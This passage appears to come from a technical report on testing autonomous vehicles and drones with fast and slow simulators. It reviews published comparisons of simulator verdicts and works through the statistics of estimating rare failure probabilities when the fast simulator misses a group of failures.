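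They ran each of 592 scenarios in a pair of simulators. They chose some scenarios at random and searched for others, to get a more even mix of passes and failures. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but only 1.7% of all 592 scenarios, or about ten, failed in both simulators. At least 21.5% failed in just one simulator, so at most about 7% of the scenarios that failed anywhere failed in both.

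Missed failures were much more common than spurious ones. These percentages imply that the low-fidelity simulators reported at most about 14% of the high-fidelity failures in the sample. A footnote in the paper gives separate precision and recall figures, but they contradict the main text.

SimFusion, the search method that Sorokin and colleagues built on these results, tries to predict where the simulators will agree:

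1. The tester trains a classifier on the paired runs. From a scenario's settings, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, it predicts the probability that both simulators will give the same verdict.
2. A genetic algorithm proposes new scenarios by combining and slightly changing the most dangerous ones so far.
3. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the low-fidelity simulator. Otherwise it runs in the high-fidelity one.
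4. The results from both simulators guide the next round of the search.
5. At the end, the tester confirms the reported failures in the high-fidelity simulator.

The table shows the number of confirmed failures per search campaign, averaged over six campaigns for each test. All four methods had the same search time within each test. The surrogate method replaced some high-fidelity runs with a learned prediction of how dangerous the scenario was.

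| Test | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

In the cut-in test, the low-fidelity search ran 3,675 scenarios over the six campaigns and found no confirmed failures. Sorokin and colleagues also grouped the failures from all four methods by measurements such as speed and closest distance. The low-fidelity search found failures in 23% of the groups in the pedestrian test, none in the cut-in test and 22% in the highway test. SimFusion's figures were 94%, 100% and 88%.

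SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as high-fidelity search on average, but the classifier explains only part of this gain. When Sorokin and colleagues replaced the classifier with a random choice of simulator, SimFusion found only 17% more failures than that version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. Random choice must therefore have found about twice as many failures as high-fidelity search. Mixing the simulators seems to have helped the search even without good predictions, perhaps because each simulator led it to different scenarios.

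The classifier may also score no better than a rule that always predicts agreement. Sorokin and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Autoware Mini tests and 0.75 for FrenetiX. If those scores treat agreement as the outcome to detect, the rule would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX, given the agreement rates above.

To see what the search had missed, they took a sample of scenarios that had passed in low fidelity and reran them in high fidelity. In the pedestrian test 20% failed, and on the highway 16% did. These rates are roughly what the method allows, because a threshold of 0.8 accepts up to a 20% chance of disagreement. The search was already concentrating on dangerous scenarios, so the rate would probably be much lower among randomly drawn scenarios that passed in low fidelity.

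SimFusion used 31% fewer high-fidelity runs during the search than high-fidelity search did, but it first needed paired runs, which took 7.4 hours to collect for Autoware Mini. Spreading this time over six campaigns raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single three-hour campaign in the pedestrian test, the average would be about 150 seconds, slightly more than the 142 for high-fidelity search. None of these failures was rare by the standard of the aircraft example, since 20–40% of the scenarios in the high-fidelity searches failed.

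### Disagreement between detailed simulators

Adding detail to the fast simulator does not guarantee that the tested system will fail in the same scenarios as in the slow one. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They searched for dangerous scenarios in each simulator and replayed 400 from each in the other. They counted as a failure any collision or near miss in which the system had not detected the pedestrian.

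| Simulator used for the search | Failures found | Failed again in the other simulator | Passes | Passes that failed in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 0 |

The simulators and warning system were the same in both rows, and only the starting point of the search differed. A search exploits any weakness it finds, including errors in its simulator. A precision of 90% measured on one set of scenarios therefore may not hold on a set chosen in another way.

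Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. Broad conditions for failure carried over better than individual failures. In both simulators, every scenario the searches produced with the car at 72 km/h or faster was a failure, but the other conditions associated with failure differed. Pro-SiVIC's link to the warning system lost about 20% of its messages, so Borg and colleagues ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most common result.

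Failures that occur in two simulators can be more reliable than failures found in only one, but the best pair depends on the software under test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) used three simulators, BeamNG, Donkey Car and Udacity, to test three neural networks that keep a car in its lane. A failure shared by two simulators counted as confirmed only if it occurred in all five repeats in the third. For two of the networks, 98–99% of the sampled failures shared by BeamNG and Donkey Car were confirmed in Udacity. For the third network, the figure was about 25%, but it was 80% when the search used BeamNG and Udacity and the failures were checked in Donkey Car.

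The same work trained a classifier to predict disagreements between BeamNG and Donkey Car. When the researchers sorted the roads by curvature and number of turns, the predicted disagreements lay between the passing and failing groups. This suggests that the edges of the two simulators' failure regions differed, which is easier to correct than if one simulator lacked part of the region entirely. But these were predictions on simple empty roads, and SimFusion's cut-in test shows that failure regions can overlap far less.

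### From simulation to the track and into flight

Comparisons with real vehicles use fewer runs because each run takes a lot of work. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 1,294 encounters in which a car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. About 2% were unsafe. They then ran seven of the scenarios on a test track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day.

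Two of the seven scenarios had been unsafe in simulation, and five of their eight track runs were unsafe, including one collision. The other five had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. In the one unsafe run, the car came within 1.94 meters of the pedestrian, measured between their centers, compared with 5.85 meters in simulation. The simulated distance was larger than that of one scenario chosen as clearly safe. Fremont and colleagues had classed the scenario as marginal because similar scenarios failed, and those failures were a better warning than the simulated distance.

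These results support using simulation to choose track tests, but they provide little evidence about how often simulation misses a failure. If the runs were independent, one unsafe run in 15 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 28%.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a small model car to find which parts of a simulation make its results differ from reality. They tested two driving systems. One locates obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path, and the other is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. They ran each system in reality, in full simulation, and in two setups that combined a real moving car with simulation. The table shows how many runs failed.

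| System and setting | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles added to real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor and planner, difficult track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, difficult track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator missed every failure of one system on the difficult track and produced only spurious failures for the other. When the researchers gave the planner the exact obstacle positions, it passed all eight runs in both reality and simulation, so the real failures came from perception. Using a real car with simulated sensor data removed the errors in the car's motion but left most of the disagreement between simulation and reality. A hardware-in-the-loop rig that feeds synthetic images to a real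 flight computer could have the same weakness. The driving software ran on a workstation in every arrangement, so the experiment does not show what effect the onboard computer would have had.

Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six simulated drone failures on a real aircraft, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between two flight modes, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. The other two failures involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers an automatic response when the drone crosses it. After crossing the boundary, the simulated drone did not respond to the pilot's command, but the real one did. Over 18 months of ordinary development, with hundreds of real flights, the developers had found only one of the failures that the simulated search exposed.

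A failure can also be common in reality and absent from simulation. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a bug that affected about one in seven real take-offs of a drone system for several months and never appeared in its simulator. Agreement on ordinary performance would not rule out such a bug. In *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024), the position errors of a drone flying in circles had a correlation of 0.65 between simulation and flight, which measures how well the simulator predicts tracking accuracy but not whether it would show the drone failing to take off.

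### What makes the verdicts differ

Some simplifications mainly hide failures, while others can also produce spurious ones. The military cases below are hypothetical.

A simulator with perfect sensing mostly misses failures, because software that always receives the correct position of an obstacle cannot fail by misjudging it. In the collision that Fremont and colleagues recorded, the car's software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A hypothetical military example is an uncrewed truck that follows a convoy through dust. The fast simulator gives the truck the exact position of the vehicle ahead, but the real laser scanner loses that vehicle behind the dust, and the truck keeps driving when the convoy stops. Synthetic sensor data that looks wrong can both hide real failures and create false ones, as happened with the camera network on the model car.

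Simplified motion can also hide real failures or produce false ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues' simulated car had a left-turn radius 45% smaller than the real car's, which could make an obstacle look easier to avoid. Shrinah and Eder's path simulator moves the drone in a straight line during each step, so the drone cannot drift or overshoot. By contrast, the work with three driving simulators suggests that weaker steering in Udacity caused many of the failures found only there. For a hypothetical cargo drone flying through a valley, a model that ignores the cargo's weight might show the drone clearing a ridge it would really hit, while a model with too wide a turning circle might show it hitting a valley wall it would really avoid.

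Testers can often reduce this error by measuring the vehicle. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compared 50 simulated and 50 real flights of a drone through a narrow gap. The simulator underestimated the drone's median peak tilt by 42% and its median peak rotation speed by 15%. These differences fell to 4% and 6% after the researchers corrected the simulated drone's mass, resistance to rotation and motor response, including a motor delay of about 14 milliseconds.

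Coarse time steps may delay a reaction that would have prevented a failure, producing a spurious one, as could happen in the crosswalk simulators of Koren and colleagues. They may also skip a brief failure. Suppose, for example, that two uncrewed aircraft approach head-on at a combined 100 meters per second and must never come within 10 meters of each other. If they fly straight through the same point, they break the rule for only 0.2 seconds, so a simulator that checks the distance every 0.5 seconds would miss the violation 60% of the time. Testers can avoid this by calculating the closest approach between steps. High-fidelity simulators have time steps too. Sorokin and colleagues, for example, ran CARLA at 0.15 seconds per step.

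Leaving out disturbances usually makes the simulated world too easy. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator more benign than reality creates false confidence. When Chambers and colleagues added noise to the GPS signal in simulation, one of the failures they found was a drone switching repeatedly between landing and taking off. A simulator with perfect GPS would have missed it. A hypothetical patrol boat might avoid traffic reliably in a simulation without radar interference, but lose track of a small craft at sea when a nearby friendly ship's radar interferes with its own. Adding disturbances that are too strong would instead produce spurious failures.

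Random variation between repeated runs of the same scenario creates apparent missed and spurious failures even when neither simulator is wrong on average. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and several processes running at once as possible causes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports inconsistent verdicts in 1–5% of simulated driving tests, whereas Osikowicz and colleagues, as summarized in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA might be inconsistent. Sorokin and colleagues saw little inconsistency in early experiments with their own simulators and reran the scenarios where it occurred.

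Suppose an uncrewed helicopter repeats the same ship landing on a hardware rig, and the results differ because its computer's timing varies. If it fails in 60% of repeats, any two repeats would give the same result only 52% of the time, and even the best fast simulator would match a single rig run only 60% of the time. Testers should therefore compare failure rates over several repeats before they blame the fast simulator for a disagreement.

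### What paired data from a defense program would settle

A defense program could measure precision fairly quickly. At five minutes each, the uncrewed aircraft's testers could replay 100 flagged scenarios on a rig in a little over eight hours. If the true precision were 40%, their estimate would have a standard error of about five percentage points. They would learn how much rig time spurious failures waste, but not how many failures the fast simulator misses.

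Recall is much harder to measure. In the aircraft example, about 1 in 50,000 scenarios that pass in the fast simulator is a missed failure. Running 1,000 randomly chosen passes on the rig would take three and a half days and probably reveal none. The testers could then conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 passes are missed failures. That limit is 30 times the aircraft's total failure probability, so they would still know almost nothing about recall.

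A more practical approach starts with high-fidelity failures that testers found without the fast simulator, such as those from a search on the rig, flight incidents or earlier operational tests. The testers would recreate each one in the fast simulator with the same recorded disturbances and count how many fail there too. If 40 out of 50 did, the estimated recall would be 80%, with a standard error of about six percentage points. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of failure in the collection. For example, a rig search guided by miss distance might never find failures that happen without warning, and the fast simulator might miss those as well.

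The program should also record how close each missed failure came to failing in the fast simulator. Small margins would suggest that the edges of the failure regions differ between the two simulators, so testers could replay more near misses. Wide margins in haze would point to a missing sensor effect, and testers would need to improve the fast simulator or choose some hazy scenarios for the rig without using it. Separate counts for clear air, haze and heavy processor load would keep good agreement in one condition from hiding poor agreement in another.

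Such data would show whether the civilian results carry over to one military system, but the program would have to keep the data up to date. The model car's two driving systems had opposite errors in the same simulator, so retraining the aircraft's software could change how much the two simulators' failures overlap, even if neither simulator changed. Comparing the fast simulator with a rig would also not show whether the rig matches real flight. To check that, the program would need to fly some of the same scenarios, including a few that the aircraft's software passes on the rig but that lie close to known failures.

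## What happens when the fast simulator misses a group of failures

In the aircraft example, the fast simulator misses 20% of the real failures, or 0.2 of the 1.0 per 10,000 scenarios. Suppose the missed failures form a single group, all caused by dropped tracks in haze over cluttered terrain. The fast simulator has no camera model, so it shows these encounters passing with a safety margin of about 300 meters. None of the methods is likely to find this group in a few thousand slow runs without some further clue, and some produce an estimate that looks precise even though it leaves the group out.

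### Screening and adaptive search

A developer who screens with the fast simulator and replays 1,000 flagged scenarios finds about 400 real failures, none of them from the haze group. Fixing every failure the screen can find would cut the failure probability from 1.0 to 0.2 in 10,000, but the developer would then see no sign that any failures remained.

An adaptive search can also miss the failures in haze, as in the earlier case where the linked model had slow-simulator results only from clear air. If the model predicts a margin of 300 meters in haze, with a standard deviation of 25 meters, a failure is 12 standard deviations away, and the selection rule ranks almost any other scenario higher. The model then classifies the whole haze group as passes. Even if it classifies every other scenario correctly, the estimated failure probability is 0.8 in 10,000.

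### A precise estimate of the wrong quantity

Importance sampling confined to the flagged scenarios gives the same figure with a small error bar. Each run has the weight $P_L$ = 0.0002, and 40% of the runs fail. After 1,000 slow runs, and with $P_L$ known accurately from the fast simulator, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat p = 0.0002\times 0.4 = 0.00008, \qquad \text{SE} = 0.0002\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{1000}} \approx 0.000003$$

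or 0.80 in 10,000 with a standard error of 0.03. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86, and the true value of 1.00 is more than six standard errors away. Further runs only narrow the interval around 0.80.

A biasing distribution that is positive everywhere satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate, but it can go wrong in the same way. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a system with one normally distributed input that fails at both extremes. Suppose the system fails when the input is above 4 or below −4, but the tester knows only about the upper region and draws from a normal distribution centered on 4. The chance that a draw falls below −4 is less than 1 in a thousand trillion, so the estimate settles at half the true failure probability.

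Arief and colleagues prove that the true relative error in such cases grows exponentially as the failures become more extreme. The error the tester calculates from the sample grows much more slowly, so the tester gets no warning. They add that the cross-entropy method can have the same problem if its final distribution leaves out a failure region. Splitting methods, which approach a rare failure by repeatedly copying and varying the runs that came closest to it, can also have this problem.

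### Adding runs from the nominal distribution

Defensive sampling draws a fixed share of the runs from the nominal distribution, so every scenario keeps some chance of selection. In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) recommends a share between 10% and 50%. If the share is $\lambda$, no importance weight can exceed $1/\lambda$, and the variance is at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of plain sampling.

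This protection adds little error when the biasing distribution is already good. When Hesterberg estimated a probability of 1 in 100 from 40 draws, adding a 10% share raised the mean squared error by about a tenth, and a 50% share roughly doubled it. Even with the 50% share, the error was only about a twentieth of the error from plain sampling.

For the aircraft, a 10% share gives

$$q(x) = 0.1\,\pi(x) + 0.9\,\frac{\pi(x)\,I_L(x)}{P_L}$$

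where $I_L(x)$ is 1 if the fast simulator flags the scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\pi/q$ takes only two values:

$$w_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{1}{0.1+0.9/0.0002} \approx 0.00022, \qquad w_{\text{passed}} = \frac{1}{0.1} = 10$$

The estimate is now unbiased. But only 100 of the 1,000 runs come from the nominal distribution, and the haze group makes up 1 in 50,000 of its scenarios, so the expected number of hits on the group is 100 × 0.00002, or 0.002. A single hit would add 10/1,000, or 0.01, to the estimate, which is 100 times the true failure probability.

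The variance per run is the sum of each group's probability times its weight, minus $p^2$:

$$0.00008\times0.00022 + 0.00002\times10 - 0.0001^2 \approx 0.0002$$

Almost all of the variance comes from the haze group. Dividing the variance by 1,000 runs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.5 in 10,000. Plain sampling has a variance of about 0.0001 per run, so its standard error over 1,000 runs is only 3.2 in 10,000.

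A tester would almost never see this large error. In 998 of 1,000 test campaigns, no run would hit the haze group, and the estimate would be about 0.80 in 10,000 with an apparent standard error of 0.03, much as before. In the other two, the estimate would be about 101 in 10,000. The average over the campaigns would be the correct 1.00 in 10,000, but no single campaign would give an estimate near that. After a hit, the tester should distrust the estimate but keep the scenario, because it is a confirmed failure of a kind that nobody had found.

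Raising the nominal share reduces the error, but only slowly. In this example, defensive sampling has a smaller variance than plain sampling only if the nominal share exceeds 20%, the share of failures that the fast simulator misses. At a nominal share of 50%, the standard error for 1,000 runs is 2.0 in 10,000. The best share is about 97%, and even then an error of 10% would take about 210,000 slow runs, or two years on one rig. The tester couldn't choose that share in advance, because it depends on the probability of the missed group. If a pilot run contained no failures from that group, the tester would estimate that the best share is close to zero.

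### Control variates

A control variate estimate stays unbiased no matter how many failures the fast simulator misses, because its correction averages zero and every failure in the slow simulator counts at full weight, including those in haze.

The shared scenarios come from the nominal distribution, so they rarely include failures. A thousand of them contain 0.1 slow failures on average, and 0.02 from the haze group. In about 80% of campaigns, the shared scenarios produce no failures in either simulator. With the coefficient $\alpha$ at its best value of 0.4 and a very large number of fast runs, the estimate in those campaigns is 0.4 × 2 in 10,000, or 0.8 in 10,000 again. That figure comes entirely from the fast simulator and from a value of $\alpha$ that the tester must already have known.

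The table compares the methods after 1,000 slow runs. The estimates and errors are failures per 10,000 scenarios, and the true value is 1.0.

| Method | Most likely estimate | Average estimate | True standard error | Expected hits on the missed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| Importance sampling, flagged scenarios only | about 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Importance sampling with a 10% nominal share | about 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.002 |
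| Control variate | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.02 |

### How many passes to audit

A direct way to look for missed failures is to draw scenarios that pass in the fast simulator at random and run them in the slow one. If 1 in 50,000 of these passes is really a failure, the number of runs $N$ needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one satisfies

$$(1-0.00002)^N = 0.05, \qquad N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00002)} \approx 150{,}000$$

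At five minutes per run, that is about 17 months on one rig. The audit of SimFusion needed only a sample of dangerous scenarios because 16–20% of the passes it reran were missed failures.

An audit that finds no failures still sets an upper limit on how common missed failures could be. The table shows that limit at 95% confidence. The last column adds to it the 95% upper limit for real failures among the flagged scenarios, which is 0.85 in 10,000. Because the total combines two 95% limits, it holds with at least 90% confidence.

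| Passes audited, none failing | Time on one rig | Chance of finding a missed failure in the example | Limit on missed failures, per 10,000 | Limit on all failures, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 days | 2% | 30 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | 18% | 3.0 | 3.85 |
| 50,000 | 6 months | 63% | 0.6 | 1.45 |
| 150,000 | 17 months | 95% | 0.2 | 1.05 |

The fast simulator does little to tighten these limits. If a tester ran 10,000 scenarios from the nominal distribution in the slow simulator and none failed, the limit on the total failure rate would be 3 in 10,000 without any fast runs. Using the fast simulator makes the audit more likely to end without a failure, because the tester accounts for the flagged scenarios separately. But the tester still has to rule out a rare event by random sampling, which the fast simulator was meant to make unnecessary.

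### Using several different fast simulators

A second fast simulator helps if it detects failures in haze that the first misses. Suppose each detects 80% of the real failures. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss only 4%. But if neither models the camera, they could both miss the same 20%. The benefit of using several simulators therefore depends on their having different omissions.

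The tester also has to replay every scenario that any of the simulators flags. The search method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* instead gives lower priority to scenarios that fail in only some simulators. It raised the average share of failures that proved valid from 47% with one simulator to 70%. For the aircraft, though, it would make the search less likely to find a haze failure that only one fast simulator detected.

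Combining estimates from several simulators can also hide disagreement between them. The fusion formula of Kramer and colleagues assumes that every estimate is unbiased and gives more weight to those with less variance. Suppose the first simulator leads to an estimate of 0.80 in 10,000 with a standard error of 0.03. The second, which covers the haze group, leads to 1.00 with a standard error of 0.05. The fused estimate is 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.03, still far from the truth. The two original estimates differ by more than three standard errors, which is a clear sign that at least one is wrong. A tester should compare the estimates before fusing them. Drawing scenarios from an equal mixture of the biasing distributions is safer, because the haze group still appears half as often as with the second simulator alone.

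### Loosening the failure threshold

Another remedy is to rerun the fast simulator's near misses, as well as its failures, in the slow simulator. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) shows how wide the band of near misses must be to guarantee a given accuracy.

They first showed that a close approximation can still give the wrong failure probability. In one of their examples, the true margin is always zero, which counts as a pass, so the failure probability is zero. A surrogate that puts the margin at $-1/N$ predicts failure every time, however large $N$ is. The example is artificial because every scenario lies exactly on the boundary, but it shows that a small average error in the margin does not guarantee a small error in the failure probability.

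Their method accepts the surrogate's verdict when its margin is far from zero and runs the true model when the margin is within a threshold $\gamma$ of zero. In the aircraft example, the fast simulator takes the place of the surrogate and the slow one that of the true model. If $L$ and $H$ are their margins, the method can give a wrong verdict only where they differ by more than $\gamma$. A standard inequality limits how often that happens:

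$$P\left(|H-L|>\gamma\right) \le \left(\frac{e_s}{\gamma}\right)^s, \qquad e_s = \left(\mathbb{E}\,|H-L|^s\right)^{1/s}$$

Here $e_s$ measures the average size of the difference and $s$ is at least 1. With $s=2$, it is the root-mean-square difference. To keep the error in the failure probability below $\varepsilon$, the tester therefore needs

$$\gamma \ge \frac{e_s}{\varepsilon^{1/s}}$$

This guarantee holds even for a poor surrogate, but the band may be too wide to save any slow runs. Suppose the aircraft's two simulators differ by a root-mean-square of 20 meters, and the tester wants an error below 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the failure probability. The threshold is then 20/√0.00001, or about 6,300 meters. The average miss distance in the earlier control variate example was about 630 meters, so nearly every scenario would need a slow run. Li and Xiu note that their formula is an upper bound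 and that fewer runs may be enough in practice.

The tester also has to know the average difference, which the haze group barely affects. An error of 300 meters in 1 of 50,000 scenarios raises the root-mean-square difference only from 20.00 to 20.04 meters. A comparison of 1,000 random scenarios would probably contain no haze failures. Li and Xiu acknowledge that testers rarely know a surrogate's accuracy, and *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) calls the dependence on that accuracy a notable drawback.

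Li and Xiu therefore also offer an iterative version that needs no threshold. It sorts a large random sample by how close the surrogate's margin is to zero, then replaces, in batches, the surrogate's pass-or-fail results with the true ones until a batch hardly changes the estimate. They tested it on a simple equation with a random decay rate and a failure probability of about 0.0035. They used a million samples and batches of 100, and stopped at the first batch that did not change the estimate.

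| Order of the polynomial surrogate | True model runs | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28,700 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 9 | 600 | 0.0006 |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |

With the fifth-order surrogate, the method stopped early with an error of about 70% relative to plain sampling of the same million points. The error was smaller with the cruder third-order surrogate. The aircraft's haze group could cause the same problem. The method would correct the near misses first, reach a batch in which the two simulators agreed, and stop long before it got to margins of 300 meters.

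*Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (Li and Stinis, 2015) improves the surrogate by dividing the range of inputs into pieces and fitting a simple polynomial in each. One version estimates the failure probability separately in each piece, which takes more runs of the true model but is more accurate. For the aircraft, estimating the failure probability separately for haze would at least keep the method from stopping just because the simulators agreed in clear air, but only if haze was one of the inputs.

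A wider band works well when missed failures are near misses in the fast simulator. The earlier figure of about 540 slow runs for a 10% error was based on that assumption. Suppose instead that the band has to extend to 300 meters and contains a tenth of all scenarios. The haze failures are then 1 in 5,000 of the scenarios in the band, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 15,000 slow runs, or seven and a half weeks. If the fast simulator showed the haze scenarios passing at 1,000 meters, this band would not contain them.

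### Aiming the audit

An audit needs far fewer runs if the tester can predict where the simulators disagree. If a classifier could narrow the fast simulator's passes to 1% while keeping the whole haze group, 1 in 500 of the remaining scenarios would be a failure. About 1,500 slow runs, taking just over five days, would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A classifier can make such predictions only if its training data include similar disagreements. Sorokin and colleagues trained theirs on a few hundred paired driving scenarios, and the simulators disagreed in more than a fifth of them. The aircraft's simulators disagree in only 140 of a million scenarios, so a random sample of 1,000 would have an 87% chance of containing no disagreements. Predictions can also get worse when the search moves to new scenarios. In a small check during Sorokin and colleagues' pedestrian test, the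 classifier's recall was 72%, down from 97% on the original data.

An engineer who knows what the fast simulator leaves out may be able to target the audit better. Suppose haze over cluttered terrain occurs in 1 of 1,000 scenarios. The missed failures then make up 2% of the scenarios in that condition, so 150 slow runs, which take 12.5 hours, give a 95% chance of finding one.

The same runs can also correct the estimate. After 1,000 slow runs in that condition, leaving out scenarios that the fast simulator flags, the tester would have about 20 failures and would estimate the probability of the haze group at 0.20 in 10,000, with a standard error of 0.04. Adding the 0.80 from the flagged scenarios gives 1.00 with a standard error of about 0.05, using 2,000 slow runs and a week on the rig. No other remedy here gives nearly as accurate an estimate from so few runs, but this one depends on someone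 suspecting the right condition. If the missed failures came from a rounding error on the flight processor, the tester would probably find no failures in the hazy runs, and the estimate would stay at 0.80.

To estimate a failure probability from an aimed audit, the tester must weight the results to correct for how much more often the audit selected each kind of scenario than the nominal distribution would have. An engineer's handpicked list can reveal failures but can't provide these weights. The tester can calculate them by drawing scenarios at random within a named condition, given a reasonable estimate of how often that condition occurs.

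### Refitting the surrogate to slow results

A surrogate that learns from slow runs can correct its mistakes only near the scenarios those runs covered. Renganathan and Booth point out that an earlier method based on Gaussian processes can miss isolated failure regions if its starting runs are not varied enough. Their method relies on draws from the nominal distribution to avoid this. For the aircraft, however, even if those draws always made up half of the slow runs, they would produce only one haze failure per 100,000 slow runs on average.

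Peherstorfer and colleagues describe another approach that first learns the failure boundary from the fast model, then adds samples where the fast and slow boundaries differ. This suits a failure region whose edge is slightly out of place, but it helps less when the fast model misses a separate region entirely, because there is no nearby boundary to correct.

Refitting the surrogate becomes much more useful once a slow run finds one of the missed failures. If that run failed in haze, the refitted surrogate can predict failures in similar encounters, and the tester can run the next slow batch on those. This assumes that the surrogate's inputs include haze and clutter, and that similar settings lead to similar margins. The tester may still need a random audit or an engineer's suspicion to find the first failure.

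### What a tester can report

A tester can report every confirmed failure, whichever method found it. A list of 400 confirmed failures gives developers plenty to repair, but they can't use its length to estimate how often the aircraft will fail in use.

Importance sampling from the flagged scenarios can also estimate the probability of the failures in the region it searched. For the aircraft, the tester could report that scenarios that fail in both simulators have a probability of 0.80 in 10,000, with a standard error of 0.03. The report should name the version of the fast simulator, because a different version would flag a different region.

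That figure also gives a lower limit on the total failure probability, since missed failures can only add to it. With 95% confidence, the total in the slow simulator is at least 0.75 in 10,000. An official could therefore reject the aircraft if the maximum allowed were 0.5 in 10,000, even without knowing anything about the haze group, but this estimate would not be enough to accept it if the maximum were 0.9.

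Accepting the aircraft requires an upper limit on the failure probability that covers every scenario. A random audit can provide one, but after five weeks without a missed failure, the limit is still 3.85 in 10,000. A tester can get a tighter limit by making an assumption about the shape of the failure region. Arief and colleagues assume that the inputs can be arranged so that increasing any of them never turns a failure into a pass. Under that assumption, a neural network can learn a region that is certain to contain every failure, and importance sampling over that larger region gives the upper limit. According to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), the limit is tight only if the training samples lie close to the true boundary.

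For the aircraft, the assumption may be reasonable for haze, because thicker haze rarely helps the camera. It is doubtful for the speed of crossing traffic, because faster traffic may leave the aircraft less time to react, but even faster traffic may pass before the aircraft reaches the point where their paths cross.

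## When the saving covers the cost

A fast simulator saves money only if the slow runs it replaces would cost more than building, checking and running it. Published speedups often count only the running costs. Those costs alone give one break-even rule for control variates and another for screening, and a program has to add the costs of building and checking the simulator to both.

### Break-even for a control variate

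Chaudhuri and Willcox write that control variates need a strong correlation between the models and a sufficiently lower cost for the fast one. The earlier formula for the squared error relative to plain sampling, with correlation $r$ and cost ratio $w$, shows how much lower. The method breaks even when the relative error equals 1:

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}+r\sqrt{w}=1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w=\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-r^2}\right)^2}{r^2}$$

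| Correlation | Highest cost ratio that breaks even | Speed advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.4% | 42 times |
| 0.57 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.70 | 17% | 6 times |
| 0.90 | 39% | 2.5 times |
| 0.99 | 75% | 1.3 times |

A simulator that is only twice as fast ($w = 0.5$) gives no gain even at a correlation of 0.9. The squared error is 1.15 times that of plain sampling, so the tester would do better to spend the whole budget on slow runs. To give a gain, such a simulator would need a correlation above 0.94. For rare failures, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall, so a correlation of 0.94 corresponds, for example, to precision and recall of about 94% each.

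The aircraft's fast simulator has a correlation of 0.57 and a cost ratio of 0.1%, far below its limit of 10%. Its gain is still only the factor of 1.4 calculated earlier.

### Break-even for screening

A screening tester pays for the fast runs that produce a candidate and for one slow run to confirm it, and repeats this until a candidate turns out to be real. Let $k_L$ be the number of fast runs per candidate and $k_H$ the number of slow runs it takes to find a failure by searching in the slow simulator alone. Measured in slow runs, screening pays if

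$$\frac{k_L\,w+1}{\text{precision}} < k_H$$

For the aircraft, the left side is (5,000/1,000 + 1)/0.4, or 15 slow runs, and random sampling in the slow simulator takes 10,000.

The right side should use the best search available, since almost any screen looks good compared with random sampling. Suppose the fast simulator were only ten times as fast as the slow one. Finding and confirming a failure would then take the equivalent of about 1,250 slow runs, an eighth of what random sampling needs. But if a steered search in the slow simulator could find a failure in 200 runs, the screen would be wasteful unless steering also helped in the fast simulator. If steering cut the fast runs per candidate from 5,000 to 500, the total would fall to the equivalent of about 130 slow runs.

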